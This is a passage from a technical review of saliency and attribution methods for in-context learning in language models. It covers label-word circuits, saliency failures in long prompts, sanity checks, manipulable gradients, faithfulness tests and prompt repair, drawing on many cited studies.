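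GPT2-XL was a poor classifier in these tests, with 15.4% accuracy on the four emotions, where random guessing would give 25%. Wang and colleagues compared the model mainly with its own answers, so its low accuracy doesn't invalidate the results, but it limits what they show about successful in-context learning. Their test of LLaMA-33B is more reassuring. They gave it film reviews labelled "A" and "B", with eight demonstrations per label, and it reached 83.0% accuracy. The isolation and attention results followed the same pattern as before, and the labels' ordinary meanings cannot account for these results.

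### When one demonstration is enough

If a task needs several demonstrations, their links to the answer might all be important. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*) compared two tasks in LLaMA-7B. In one, the model had to name a country's capital, and a single demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 70%. In the other, it had to answer 0 for strings of fewer than six characters and 1 for longer ones. It needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy on this task, since one string gives little information about where the boundary lies.

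Zheng and colleagues applied Wang and colleagues' formula to layer 14, in the middle of the model. In both tasks, the links from the demonstrations' answers to the last position scored highest. These scores rose from the first demonstration to the last on the capitals task, but showed no such trend on the string task. Zheng and colleagues suggest that all demonstrations matter equally for the string task, while the capitals task may depend mainly on one.

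The scores don't fully support the second half of this interpretation. A steady rise toward the end is equally consistent with reliance on a single demonstration and with a general preference for later demonstrations, like the one Kossen and colleagues found.

Their patching experiments, which copy vectors from one run of the model into another, give better evidence that the tasks differ. They first copied the vector at the last position of a prompt with real demonstrations into a prompt without any. When the original prompt had three or more demonstrations, this vector restored normal performance on the capitals task, but accuracy on the string task stayed near chance (50%). They then copied the vectors at the demonstrations' answers into a prompt whose own answers were random. This improved accuracy on the string task, and copying more of these vectors improved it further.

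| Task | Normal demonstrations | Last-position vector from one prompt | Same, averaged over many prompts | Vectors at the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String length, only "a" and "b" | 78% | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| String length, all letters | 72% | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Is a digit at least 5? | 64% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| Is $y \geq x$? (16 demonstrations) | 71% | 55% | 56% | 61% |

The answer vectors did better than a single last-position vector on every task, though the averaged vector narrowly beat them on digits. The answer vectors did worse than normal demonstrations on every task, so they did not contain everything the model used.

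Another experiment removed information about string length from these vectors. This reduced accuracy in early layers but barely affected it around layer 13. By then, the answer positions seem to hold something more abstract than length, such as each string's category.

### What the label vectors hold

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar process, in which the model encodes each input, merges it with its label and later copies the result. Gao and Gao investigated the details by patching, without gradient scores. Their main experiments use tasks with two labels and up to 12 demonstrations, in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

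They separated keys from values, which a link score combines. An attention head computes both at each position. The key determines how much attention the position gets, and the value is the vector the head copies from it. In Qwen3-4B, they either swapped the two labels throughout the prompt or replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class while keeping its label. They measured the change in the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Then they patched only the values or only the keys that eight selected heads used at the label positions.

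| Change to the prompt | Whole effect on the margin | Effect through the values | Effect through the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The label affects the answer through the values, and the sentence before it does so through the keys. If the query praises a film, these heads attend more to labels that follow praise and copy them. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, which suggests that little about the sentence matters except its class.

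This supports Wang and colleagues' central claim that labels take in information from the demonstrations and the answer position later attends to those labels, but it revises their account of what happens next. The answer position doesn't need to receive the content of a review, because the review's class mainly determines which label the heads copy. A high label-to-answer score shows that the link matters, but it can't explain why the head attended to that label, because the score takes the attention weight as given.

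The layers also differ. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that write a sentence's class into its label are in layers 10 to 23 of 36, whereas Wang and colleagues found that isolating labels did the most damage in the first five of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. The two models may work differently. Isolating labels early may also damage other things, such as the model's ability to recognize the format, before it processes any classes.

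Label repetition may be another reason for caution. With arbitrary labels, the model gave the correct one only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, compared with 96% with six. Gao and Gao traced the difference to a signal that some label has appeared twice. When no label repeats, the heads that would copy a label attend mostly to the first token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues' main prompts had no repeated labels, although their results were similar with two demonstrations per label.

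#### What a link map leaves out

The absolute value of a link's score doesn't show whether the link helps or opposes the answer. In Qwen3-4B, disabling 20 of the heads that copy matching labels lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling 24 others, which push against the most recent label, raised it by 1.39. If heads of both kinds attend to the same label in the same layer, their contributions may cancel in Wang and colleagues' formula. Taking each head's absolute value before summing would prevent the cancellation, but still wouldn't show that the heads have opposite effects.

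The maps also omit the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. About 40% of the effect of those 20 copying heads reached the answer through later feed-forward layers.

Links are also harder to interpret when the labels have ordinary meanings. When Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels in Qwen3-4B, 2.87 of the margin followed the demonstrations and 2.52 followed the words' meanings. The part that followed the words' meanings was mostly outside the circuit they had identified. A strong link from "positive" to the answer in the film prompt therefore doesn't show that the model learned what "positive" means from the demonstrations.

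A weak link may still belong to a group that matters. One head gave labels of the matching class a total of 0.18 of its attention when there were six, and 0.19 when there were nine. The average weight per label fell from 0.030 to 0.021, although the head relied on the group as much as before. As with overlapping demonstrations, the group's total is a better guide to its importance than the individual weights.

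## What distorts saliency scores in long prompts?

The film prompt has roughly a hundred tokens. A prompt with full-length reviews or hundreds of demonstrations can have thousands, and most of them may have little to do with any one answer. Ideally, a saliency map would score the irrelevant tokens close to zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven methods on such prompts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025) and found that most of the saliency usually fell on irrelevant text.

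### A password hidden in an essay

They hid one sentence, which gave "Yin" as the password to an invented place called Hagazin, in a long stretch of unrelated prose. The prompt began with general instructions to the model (the system prompt) and ended with a question about the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every token for its effect on the answer and calculated a hit ratio:

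$$H = \frac{\text{saliency of the system prompt, secret message and query}}{\text{saliency of the whole prompt}}$$

Even in the shortest prompts, over half of the saliency fell on the unrelated prose. At 1,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B, that share was 89% for gradient norm and 79% for AT2, the best existing method, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. At 10,000 tokens in Mistral-7B, it was 99% for gradient norm and 94% for AT2.

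In an AT2 map, much of the misplaced saliency was on punctuation and common words such as "the". Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to distinguish tokens that are prominent in the model's attention from tokens that affect the answer. This fits AT2, which is built from attention weights, but the map is weaker evidence about gradient norm, which is not built from them.

### Attention bias optimization

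Zhang and colleagues developed their replacement from an experiment with three conflicting passwords in one prompt. The model tended to give the first one. They then added a constant, or bias, to the attention scores of the second message before the softmax turned them into weights. As they increased the bias, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became more likely than the first.

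Adding a bias $\alpha$ multiplies a token's weight by $e^\alpha$ before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 0.1 becomes about 0.23. Attention bias optimization (ABO) gives each prompt token its own bias, the same in every head and layer, and adjusts the biases to minimize

$$-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term falls as the answer becomes more probable. The penalty uses $\sigma$, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so a token should keep a high bias only if extra attention to it makes the answer more probable. The learned biases are the saliency scores. ABO takes up to 200 optimization steps for each prompt, whereas gradient norm takes a single backward pass.

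In Llama-2-7B, ABO raised the best hit ratio from 21% to 42% at 1,000 tokens and from 7% to 19% at 4,000. At 10,000 tokens, it still put about 85% of the saliency on unrelated prose in both models tested at that length. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that its scores vary from run to run.

Judging from the formula, the size of the scores also depends partly on when the optimization stops. Adding the same constant to every bias leaves all the attention weights unchanged, so lowering all the biases together always reduces the penalty without changing the answer, and the objective has no minimum. A uniform shift doesn't affect the scores' ranking, but it can affect the hit ratio.

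### Share and rank

A low hit ratio doesn't necessarily mean a map ranks tokens badly. Suppose 20 relevant tokens score 10 each and 4,000 others score 0.5 each. The relevant tokens take the top 20 places, but their share of the total score is only $200/2{,}200$, or 9%. If there were only 400 other tokens, the same scores would give a share of 50%.

The share also depends on how uneven the scores are. Squaring every score in the example would raise the relevant share from 9% to 67% without changing the token ranking. A method can therefore improve its hit ratio just by producing more extreme scores, and ABO's penalty encourages this.

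A measure less affected by length is the ratio between the average score of a relevant token and that of an unrelated one. If $r$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens are relevant, this contrast is

$$k = \frac{H}{1-H} \cdot \frac{n-r}{r}$$

Zhang and colleagues include a map with equal scores for comparison. Its hit ratio of 7.2% at 1,000 tokens in Mistral-7B implies about 72 relevant tokens, which is enough to calculate the contrast from their published results:

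| Method, in Mistral-7B | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Contrast, 1,000 tokens | Contrast, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Every hit ratio falls steeply, but no contrast does. In Mistral-7B, the apparent collapse comes from the growing number of unrelated tokens, not from higher scores for them relative to the relevant ones. In Llama-2-7B, however, the contrast fell between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, from 1.6 to 1.2 for gradient norm and from 1.7 to 0.9 for gradient times input. The drop to 0.9 is a real failure, because it means the average relevant token scored lower than the average unrelated one.

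A contrast of 1.5 is also low, but it averages tokens of very different importance. The 72 relevant tokens include the system prompt's general advice about being helpful and brief, which may hardly affect the password. "Yin" could still have had the highest score in the prompt.

Some saliency on the unrelated prose may be correct. All the tokens share a fixed amount of attention, so a small change to a word in the essay can slightly alter how much the password gets. The gradient norm measures that sensitivity and can't be negative, so thousands of tiny values add up to a large total even if no edit to the essay would change the answer.

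#### A test of the ranking

Another of their experiments depends only on rank. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured the accuracy that remained. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows:

| Method | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
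| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

Gradient norm was almost as good as ABO at finding the half of the prompt that the model could do without, but far worse at finding the most important 5%. This is better evidence for ABO than the hit ratios, and it shows that gradient norm's problems in long prompts are not just a matter of share. However, removing 95% of a text leaves only scattered words, so a method also scores better if it happens to keep readable fragments.

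#### Does this contradict the results with 100 demonstrations?

Ye and colleagues found that gradient methods generally ranked the deciding demonstration at least as well among 100 demonstrations as among ten. The hit ratio can still fall, because a demonstration only has to outscore each of the others individually to rank first. If it scores 3 and the other 99 score 1 each, it ranks first with 2.9% of the total.

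The pruning results are harder to reconcile with theirs, but the two tasks differ considerably. Ye and colleagues lengthened their prompts by adding short demonstrations in the same format, and compared whole demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues ranked single tokens in ordinary prose, which allows many more chances for error. If each unrelated token independently had a 0.1% chance of outscoring the key token, the key token would rank first 37% of the time among 1,000 unrelated tokens and almost never among 10,000.

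### Adding up the background

Since longer demonstrations tend to have larger sums, small scores on unimportant tokens can determine which demonstration ranks first. Suppose ordinary tokens each score 0.5. A review of 20 tokens, one of which scores 10, totals 19.5. A review of 60 ordinary tokens totals 30, so it ranks higher even though no token in it stands out.

One possible correction is to subtract an estimate of the background, $b$, from each token's score before adding up:

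$$S(D) = \sum_{i \in D} (S_i - b)$$

With $b = 0.5$, the short review scores 9.5 and the long one scores 0. A researcher could estimate $b$ by inserting a clearly irrelevant passage and taking the median score of its tokens. But one passage may not be enough, because the background can depend on the kind of token and its position.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Kamp and colleagues looked for such preferences in a setting where no word or position should matter. They trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT, two fairly small transformers, to classify sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one dataset, the sequences contained only periods and commas. They then ran six attribution methods on 1,000 new sequences and recorded which token each method scored highest. Without a positional preference, each position should receive the highest score about equally often.

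They measured how far the scores departed from this even pattern with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the periods and commas, plain gradients had a distance of 0.53 in BERT and 0.66 in ModernBERT. In ModernBERT, the top score was very often at the start. Integrated gradients had distances of 0.11 and 0.16, but in ModernBERT they somewhat favored periods over commas. Plain gradients had the strongest positional preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the sixth, ModernBERT with sequences of different punctuation marks, their distance was 0.05, so the preference isn't a fixed property of the method.

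Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences to the methods, since nothing in the data favored any position. But the output of a model trained on random labels may still be more sensitive to the first token than to the others, in which case the plain gradient would describe the model accurately. The disagreement between methods doesn't settle this, because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities.

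Common faithfulness tests did not help either. They measure how the prediction changes when only the top-scoring token is kept or when it is removed. The changes were close to zero for all six methods because the models had learned nothing that removing a token could disrupt.

In a more natural experiment, the models had to recognize whether a text described causes and effects, which they did almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues arranged each text's three sentences in all six possible orders. If only the content mattered, the highest-scoring word would be in the first, middle and last sentence equally often. In BERT, it was more often in the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. ModernBERT showed less of a preference overall.

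These inputs were short and neither model generates text, so the results can't be applied directly to long prompts in a large language model. They are still another reason to shuffle the demonstrations before interpreting a high score at either end of the prompt. Most of the methods in Ye and colleagues' study also tended to place their top scores there on some tasks.

### Sanity checks

A saliency map might reflect something other than what the model has learned, a concern that predates research on demonstrations. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps of image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces a trained model's weights with random values, layer by layer. The other trains a model on shuffled labels until it has memorized them. In both tests, a map that explains what the original model learned should change.

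Plain gradients passed a test that randomizes the network's weights, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced practically the same maps after randomization. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird in the input image remained visible even after several layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. The outline survives because the input is one factor in the score, and multiplying an image by random numbers can leave its shapes visible. In a prompt, tokens whose embeddings have large norms could stay prominent for the same reason.

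Later work made these tests look less decisive. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the signs are kept, and that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative in practice.

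Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied similar tests to text, using four transformers related to BERT and four datasets. They compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens in each text, measuring overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets would overlap by about 14%.

For plain gradients, the average overlap was 68% between two trained models that made nearly the same predictions, and 69% between a trained model and one with a random classifier on top, so the gradient maps did not distinguish the trained model from the randomized one. For integrated gradients, the figures were 56% and 50%. Only SHAP showed a clear difference, with 65% and 29%.

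Part of this has milder explanations. Zafar and colleagues randomized only the last layers, so most of the "untrained" model was still trained and may have kept much of its sensitivity to particular words. The differences between the two working models may also be real. In a review with several words of praise, one model may rely on "superb" and the other on "gripping".

*More Than Words* (2021) found that scores for whole sentences were mostly more robust than scores for tokens. With SHAP on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was exactly the same for two equivalent BERT models in 53% of cases. These results give some reason to compare demonstrations instead of tokens, although exact agreement is also easier when there are only a few sentences to choose from.

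### Misleading gradients

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone with control over a model can change its gradients while barely changing its behavior. Their altered BERT classifier gave the same answer as the original on 99% of film-review sentences. The first word had the highest gradient-based score in 8% of sentences before the change and in 99.5% after it. In another version, the highest scores moved to common words such as "the" and "of".

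This is possible because a gradient measures a function's slope, which can change greatly while the function's value, and therefore the prediction, barely changes. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Integrated gradients is harder to mislead in this way because its scores must add up to a difference in the function's values. In the film-review test, the first word had the highest integrated-gradients score in 2.2% of sentences before the change and 2.8% after it, but a further alteration raised this to 48%.

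Gradient manipulation is most serious when one organization audits another's model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, on data that encouraged it to rely on gender, then altered it to manipulate its gradients. In a plain gradient map, gendered pronouns scored 15% above the average token before the alteration and 56% below it afterward, although the classifier was still biased. A researcher who maps an ordinary open model has less reason to suspect deliberate manipulation, and the experiment doesn't show that normal training produces gradients as misleading as these.

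### When methods disagree

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. The methods will often disagree, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives one reason why. Gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes, while methods that remove words may give the model damaged text unlike anything in its training. Two methods can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly.

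In Kamp and colleagues' experiments, the method that differed most from the others usually had the strongest preference for certain words or positions. An outlier is therefore suspect, but agreement among the other methods is much weaker evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) compared scores for features inside a language model with the measured effects of changing those features. The methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects. They could often detect a sentiment signal that Xie had inserted into a text, but were barely better than chance at locating one that Xie had deleted. Xie studied internal features rather than prompt tokens, but overlapping demonstrations can make gradients and single removals misleading in the same way.

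## How can a saliency map be tested and used to repair a prompt?

A saliency map can suggest which part of a faulty prompt to change. Tenney and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical developer who uses Google's Gemma to recommend dishes from a restaurant menu. Each demonstration gives a customer's likes and dislikes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation. In one test, the customer likes cheese but can't eat eggs, and the dish is quiche Lorraine. The model mentions the eggs in its analysis but still recommends the quiche.

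The developer then takes these steps:

1. Select the recommendation in the model's output as the text to explain.
2. Compute a score for every earlier token and add up the scores by sentence.
3. Look for demonstrations with high scores. The analysis in the second one stands out. It correctly notes that onion soup contains onions, which that customer dislikes.
4. Read the rest of that demonstration. Its recommendation is to try the soup, probably because of a copying error.
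5. Correct the recommendation and run the prompt again.

The highlighted sentence was correct, and the mistake was in the line below it. The map narrowed the search, but the developer still had to read the demonstration to find the error. Later, the developer also added an instruction to be clear about dietary restrictions, and the model answered that the quiche was unsuitable. The developer would have to test each edit alone to find out how much it contributed.

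In the tool's other debugging example, a model given worked mathematics problems picked the right numbers for a new problem but calculated the wrong result. The map was spread evenly over the earlier answers. The developer suspected that annotations spelling out each calculation were a distraction, and removed them. The new map was much more focused on the relevant numbers, but the result was still wrong, so a sharper map is not evidence that a repair has worked. The developer concluded that the model was just bad at arithmetic.

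A better answer after an edit isn't conclusive either, because almost any edit can change a model's output. *Legible Failures* (2026) controls for this. Its repair is for models that lose track of which items in a prompt belong together, and it restates the pairing just before the query. This reminder helped on average across six models, while a random pairing in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 9.6 points on average, so the benefit must have come from the reminder's content. But a wrong pairing can itself lower accuracy, so a neutral sentence would have been a fairer baseline for measuring the size of the benefit.

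### Four ways to test a map

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness relative to a set of edits and a margin of error. The scores must predict the effects of those edits within that margin, and the edits must produce inputs like those the model saw in training. The test should therefore use edits similar to the one the developer plans to make.

**Erasing a demonstration** is the most direct test, though it can miss a deciding demonstration when a default rule already gives the answer, as Ye and colleagues found. It also changes several things at once. Deleting the first film review leaves one "positive" label and two "negative" ones, and it moves all the later text. Prior knowledge can also weaken the test. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested explanations of generated biographies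 by removing the sentences each method had selected, but the effect was limited for every method because models can write plausible text from memory.

**Swapping the changed part back** starts from the edited prompt. For example, a researcher flips all the labels, restores one, and measures how much of the original logit gap returns. This can give a very different result from flipping one label in the original prompt. Suppose that the output is 1 when two demonstrations are intact and 0 when both are changed:

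| How the demonstrations combine | Drop after changing one | Rise after restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using both tests shows how the two demonstrations work together, but this can fail in a longer prompt. If any two of three demonstrations are enough, neither changing one nor restoring one has an effect, so the researcher also has to test pairs.

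**Blocking attention** leaves the text and its positions unchanged and can target a single route through the model, but it can miss information that takes another route. If the label "positive" already carries information from its review, blocking attention from the answer position to the review won't remove that information. Blocking can also disrupt the model by forcing an attention pattern that never occurs in normal use.

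**Deleting tokens in order of score** tests the map's ranking. If the map is faithful, the output should change quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted and change little when only those tokens are kept. But deletion can leave fragments like "superb jokes", or a label with no review. The output may then change because the input is strange, regardless of which tokens were deleted. The researcher should therefore at least compare the result with that of deleting the same number of random tokens.

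### Pairing gradients with interventions

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) is one of the clearest examples of using gradients and interventions together, though it studies multiple-choice questions about a passage rather than demonstrations. Across four datasets and 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them.

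Their explanation is that options placed before the passage can't attend to it. The options' internal vectors therefore contain nothing from the passage, and the model has to compare the two at the very end. The gradients fit this account. Using gradient times input, the passage received 0.797 of the total attribution when it came first and 0.335 when it came last, a 2.38-fold difference. On its own, this would be only a correlation, so they also intervened on the route from passage to options:

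| Prompt | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% | |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.5% | −26.8 points |
| Passage last | 54.5% | |
| Passage last, option vectors copied from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% | +6.0 points |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% | +8.2 points |

Blocking the route tests whether it is necessary, and copying the vectors tests whether they are enough to restore performance. Ok and Lee also tested two other explanations. The models could repeat the options about equally well in both orders, so poor recall was not the main cause. Unfamiliarity with the format was not the main cause either, because five demonstrations of the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

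The evidence is strong, but the 26.8-point loss probably overstates the importance of this route. The options can't attend to the passage in the passage-last prompt either, yet accuracy there is 12 points higher than in the blocked prompt. Some of the loss may come from the disruption that blocking causes. Blocking an equal number of links to unimportant text would help measure this. Copying the vectors also recovered only about 40% of the difference between the two orders.

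The gradient shares also need careful reading. When the passage came last, it received a third of the attribution, even though removing it barely changed accuracy.

### Measuring faithfulness in text-generating models

*ICE* compares the tokens that a map ranks highest with random tokens. In its worked example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, its confidence is 72%, and with no text at all it is 50%. The two words therefore preserve

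$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 79\%$$

of the effect. If they preserve more than 46 of 50 random selections of the same size, the map's win rate is 92%. A win rate of 50% is what we would expect from chance.

The win rate depends heavily on what happens to the other words. Instead of deleting them, *ICE* can replace them with text from other reviews, which keeps the input more natural but may introduce new words of praise or criticism. In the example, this lowers the win rate from 92% to 44%. The largest difference in the main experiments was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. A high win rate with both methods is much stronger evidence for the map than a high win rate with only one.

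Gradient scores did poorly on short film-review sentences. In deletion tests, they beat chance in only two of seven models, with a best win rate of 56.0%. On full-length reviews, they beat chance in five of the seven and reached 91.4% in Qwen 2.5. Win rates also varied with the prompt's wording, from 46.3% to 64.6% across five ways of asking GPT-2 for the sentiment of the same kind of sentence. A good result with one prompt may therefore not carry over to another.

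*ICE* found that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method did worse than random in deletion tests. Most were only slightly worse, with 16 of the 18 having win rates between 40% and 50%. Gradients were the scoring method in 14 of them.

#### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some tests are also unfair because they let different methods keep different amounts of text. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, an older pair of measures, both treat a token's score as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability and measures how closely the output matches the original. Soft-NC removes each token with that probability and measures how much the output changes. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more text under Soft-NS and removes more under Soft-NC, which can improve both results even if it ranks the tokens no better.

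Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how much this can matter. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while plain gradients kept 21. Random scores also got the better Soft-NS result, 0.132 against 0.087. To make the comparison fair, they raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that

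$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the share that should stay or go. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.36 keep half of the tokens on average. Their squares, 0.41 and 0.13, keep only 27%, although the ranking is the same. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the squared scores return to 0.64 and 0.36, so both maps get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize each curve by the area under it.

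No method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency test, and most beat random scores only when about half or more of the text remained. For short film-review sentences, keeping words with large gradients preserved the output better than keeping random words in both models tested. But removing those words changed the output less than removing random ones, with scores of 0.290 against 0.312 in one model and 0.374 against 0.466 in the other. A map can evidently identify words that are sufficient for an answer without identifying those that are necessary.

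Huang and Chan also used their measures to test their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention scores. It had the best average in the removal test for both models. The lead was small for one model, at 0.520 against 0.517 for DeepLIFT. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 against 0.887 for the other model, but this lead depended on one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and raw attention 0.57.

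### Do the newer scores do better?

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* tries to detect effects that plain gradients miss. Its score for token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ follows attention from the token to the answer, $S_i$ measures how the gradient itself changes near the token's embedding, and $I_i$ measures how much the prediction changes when the researcher masks the token. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance, and both are normally 0.5.

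In one test with GPT-J, *HETA* reports a Soft-NC score of 10.3 for its method and 2.05 for the best rival. However, Soft-NC is the older measure, which does not control how much text each method removes. The paper also introduces a dataset in which an unrelated story precedes the evidence for an answer. It scores each method by subtracting the share of attribution on the story from the share on the evidence. This score cannot exceed 1, but the table gives 4.80 for the paper's method with GPT-J. The scale must differ from the stated one, so the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

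*HETA* doesn't solve the problem of overlapping demonstrations either. In the earlier example, $f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$, masking either demonstration alone has no effect, so $I$ is zero. $S$ uses only the second derivative with respect to each input separately, which is also zero because $f$ is linear in each input when the other is fixed. Both demonstrations would therefore score zero, as they do with plain gradients.

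A different approach avoids gradients and deletion altogether. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, ask how probable the response would be if one token of the prompt were unknown:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_v P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at } i)\; P(v \text{ at } i \mid \text{rest of prompt})}$$

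The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, giving more weight to likely replacements. This keeps the altered prompts fairly natural and requires only the model's probabilities, but it can hide the effect of a predictable token. Suppose the model answers "positive" with probability 0.95, and flipping the first label would lower this to 0.75. If the rest of the prompt makes the original label 90% likely and the flipped one 10% likely, the denominator is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.93$. The label's score is then only 0.02, although flipping it would lower the log-probability by 0.24. Labels are usually predictable from their reviews, so this score is poorly suited to studying flipped labels.

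Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with five others on six models and seven prompts. They report that it did better than the others or came close in most cases. The test was small, and no model had more than 2 billion parameters. The method tries the whole vocabulary at each position, so it needs far more computation than a gradient, as attention bias optimization also does.

Their scores did lead to one odd but successful repair. Llama-3.2-1B gave a garbled answer to a question about a short text introduced by the word "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, which meant that other tokens would have made the response more likely. Replacing "Passage" with either "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a more coherent answer.

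### Scoring whole demonstrations

*DETAIL* (2024) scores each demonstration as a unit instead of adding up token scores. It treats in-context learning as if the model were fitting a small regression to the demonstrations, and asks how giving one demonstration more weight would affect the error on the query. To do this, it takes the model's internal vector just before each label, fits a regression from these vectors to the labels, and computes

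$$\mathcal{I}_i = \nabla L_{\text{query}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i$$

Here $L$ is the squared error, the gradients are with respect to the regression's weights, and $H$ is the average curvature of the error over the demonstrations. This is an influence function, a standard estimate of how training examples affect a trained model. A positive score means the demonstration helps.

A version with one number per review shows how it works. Let $m$ be 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and let the label $y$ be 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". Suppose the fourth film review, a complaint, has the wrong label. Without the penalty that the full method adds to keep the weights small, the best-fitting weight is 0.5. For a query that praises a film, the scores are as follows:

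| Demonstration | $m$ | $y$ | Influence on the query | Influence on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth, mislabelled | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

The mislabelled review has a harmful influence on the query. It also has by far the largest influence on itself, because it fits the others badly. *DETAIL* uses each demonstration's influence on itself to look for wrong labels. In prompts where 4 of 20 demonstrations were mislabelled, this method found them much faster than chance, while erasing each demonstration in turn did little better than chance.

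In another test, the researchers used several methods to choose which 10 of 20 demonstrations to remove, then measured Vicuna-7B's accuracy. The labels were arbitrary letters.

| Dataset | *DETAIL* | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 60.7% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 46.9% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 55.5% | 44.2% | 43.5% | 45.7% |
| Subjective or objective | 74.7% | 65.8% | 66.5% | 65.4% |
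| News topics | 41.2% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 37.9% |

Integrated gradients and LIME were no better than random removal overall, and integrated gradients took about 100 times as long as *DETAIL*. But *DETAIL* is designed to measure whether a demonstration helps the model reach the correct label. A demonstration can be influential but harmful, so a map of influence alone is a poor guide to which ones to remove. Accuracy on film reviews was also low for a choice between two labels, even with the best method.

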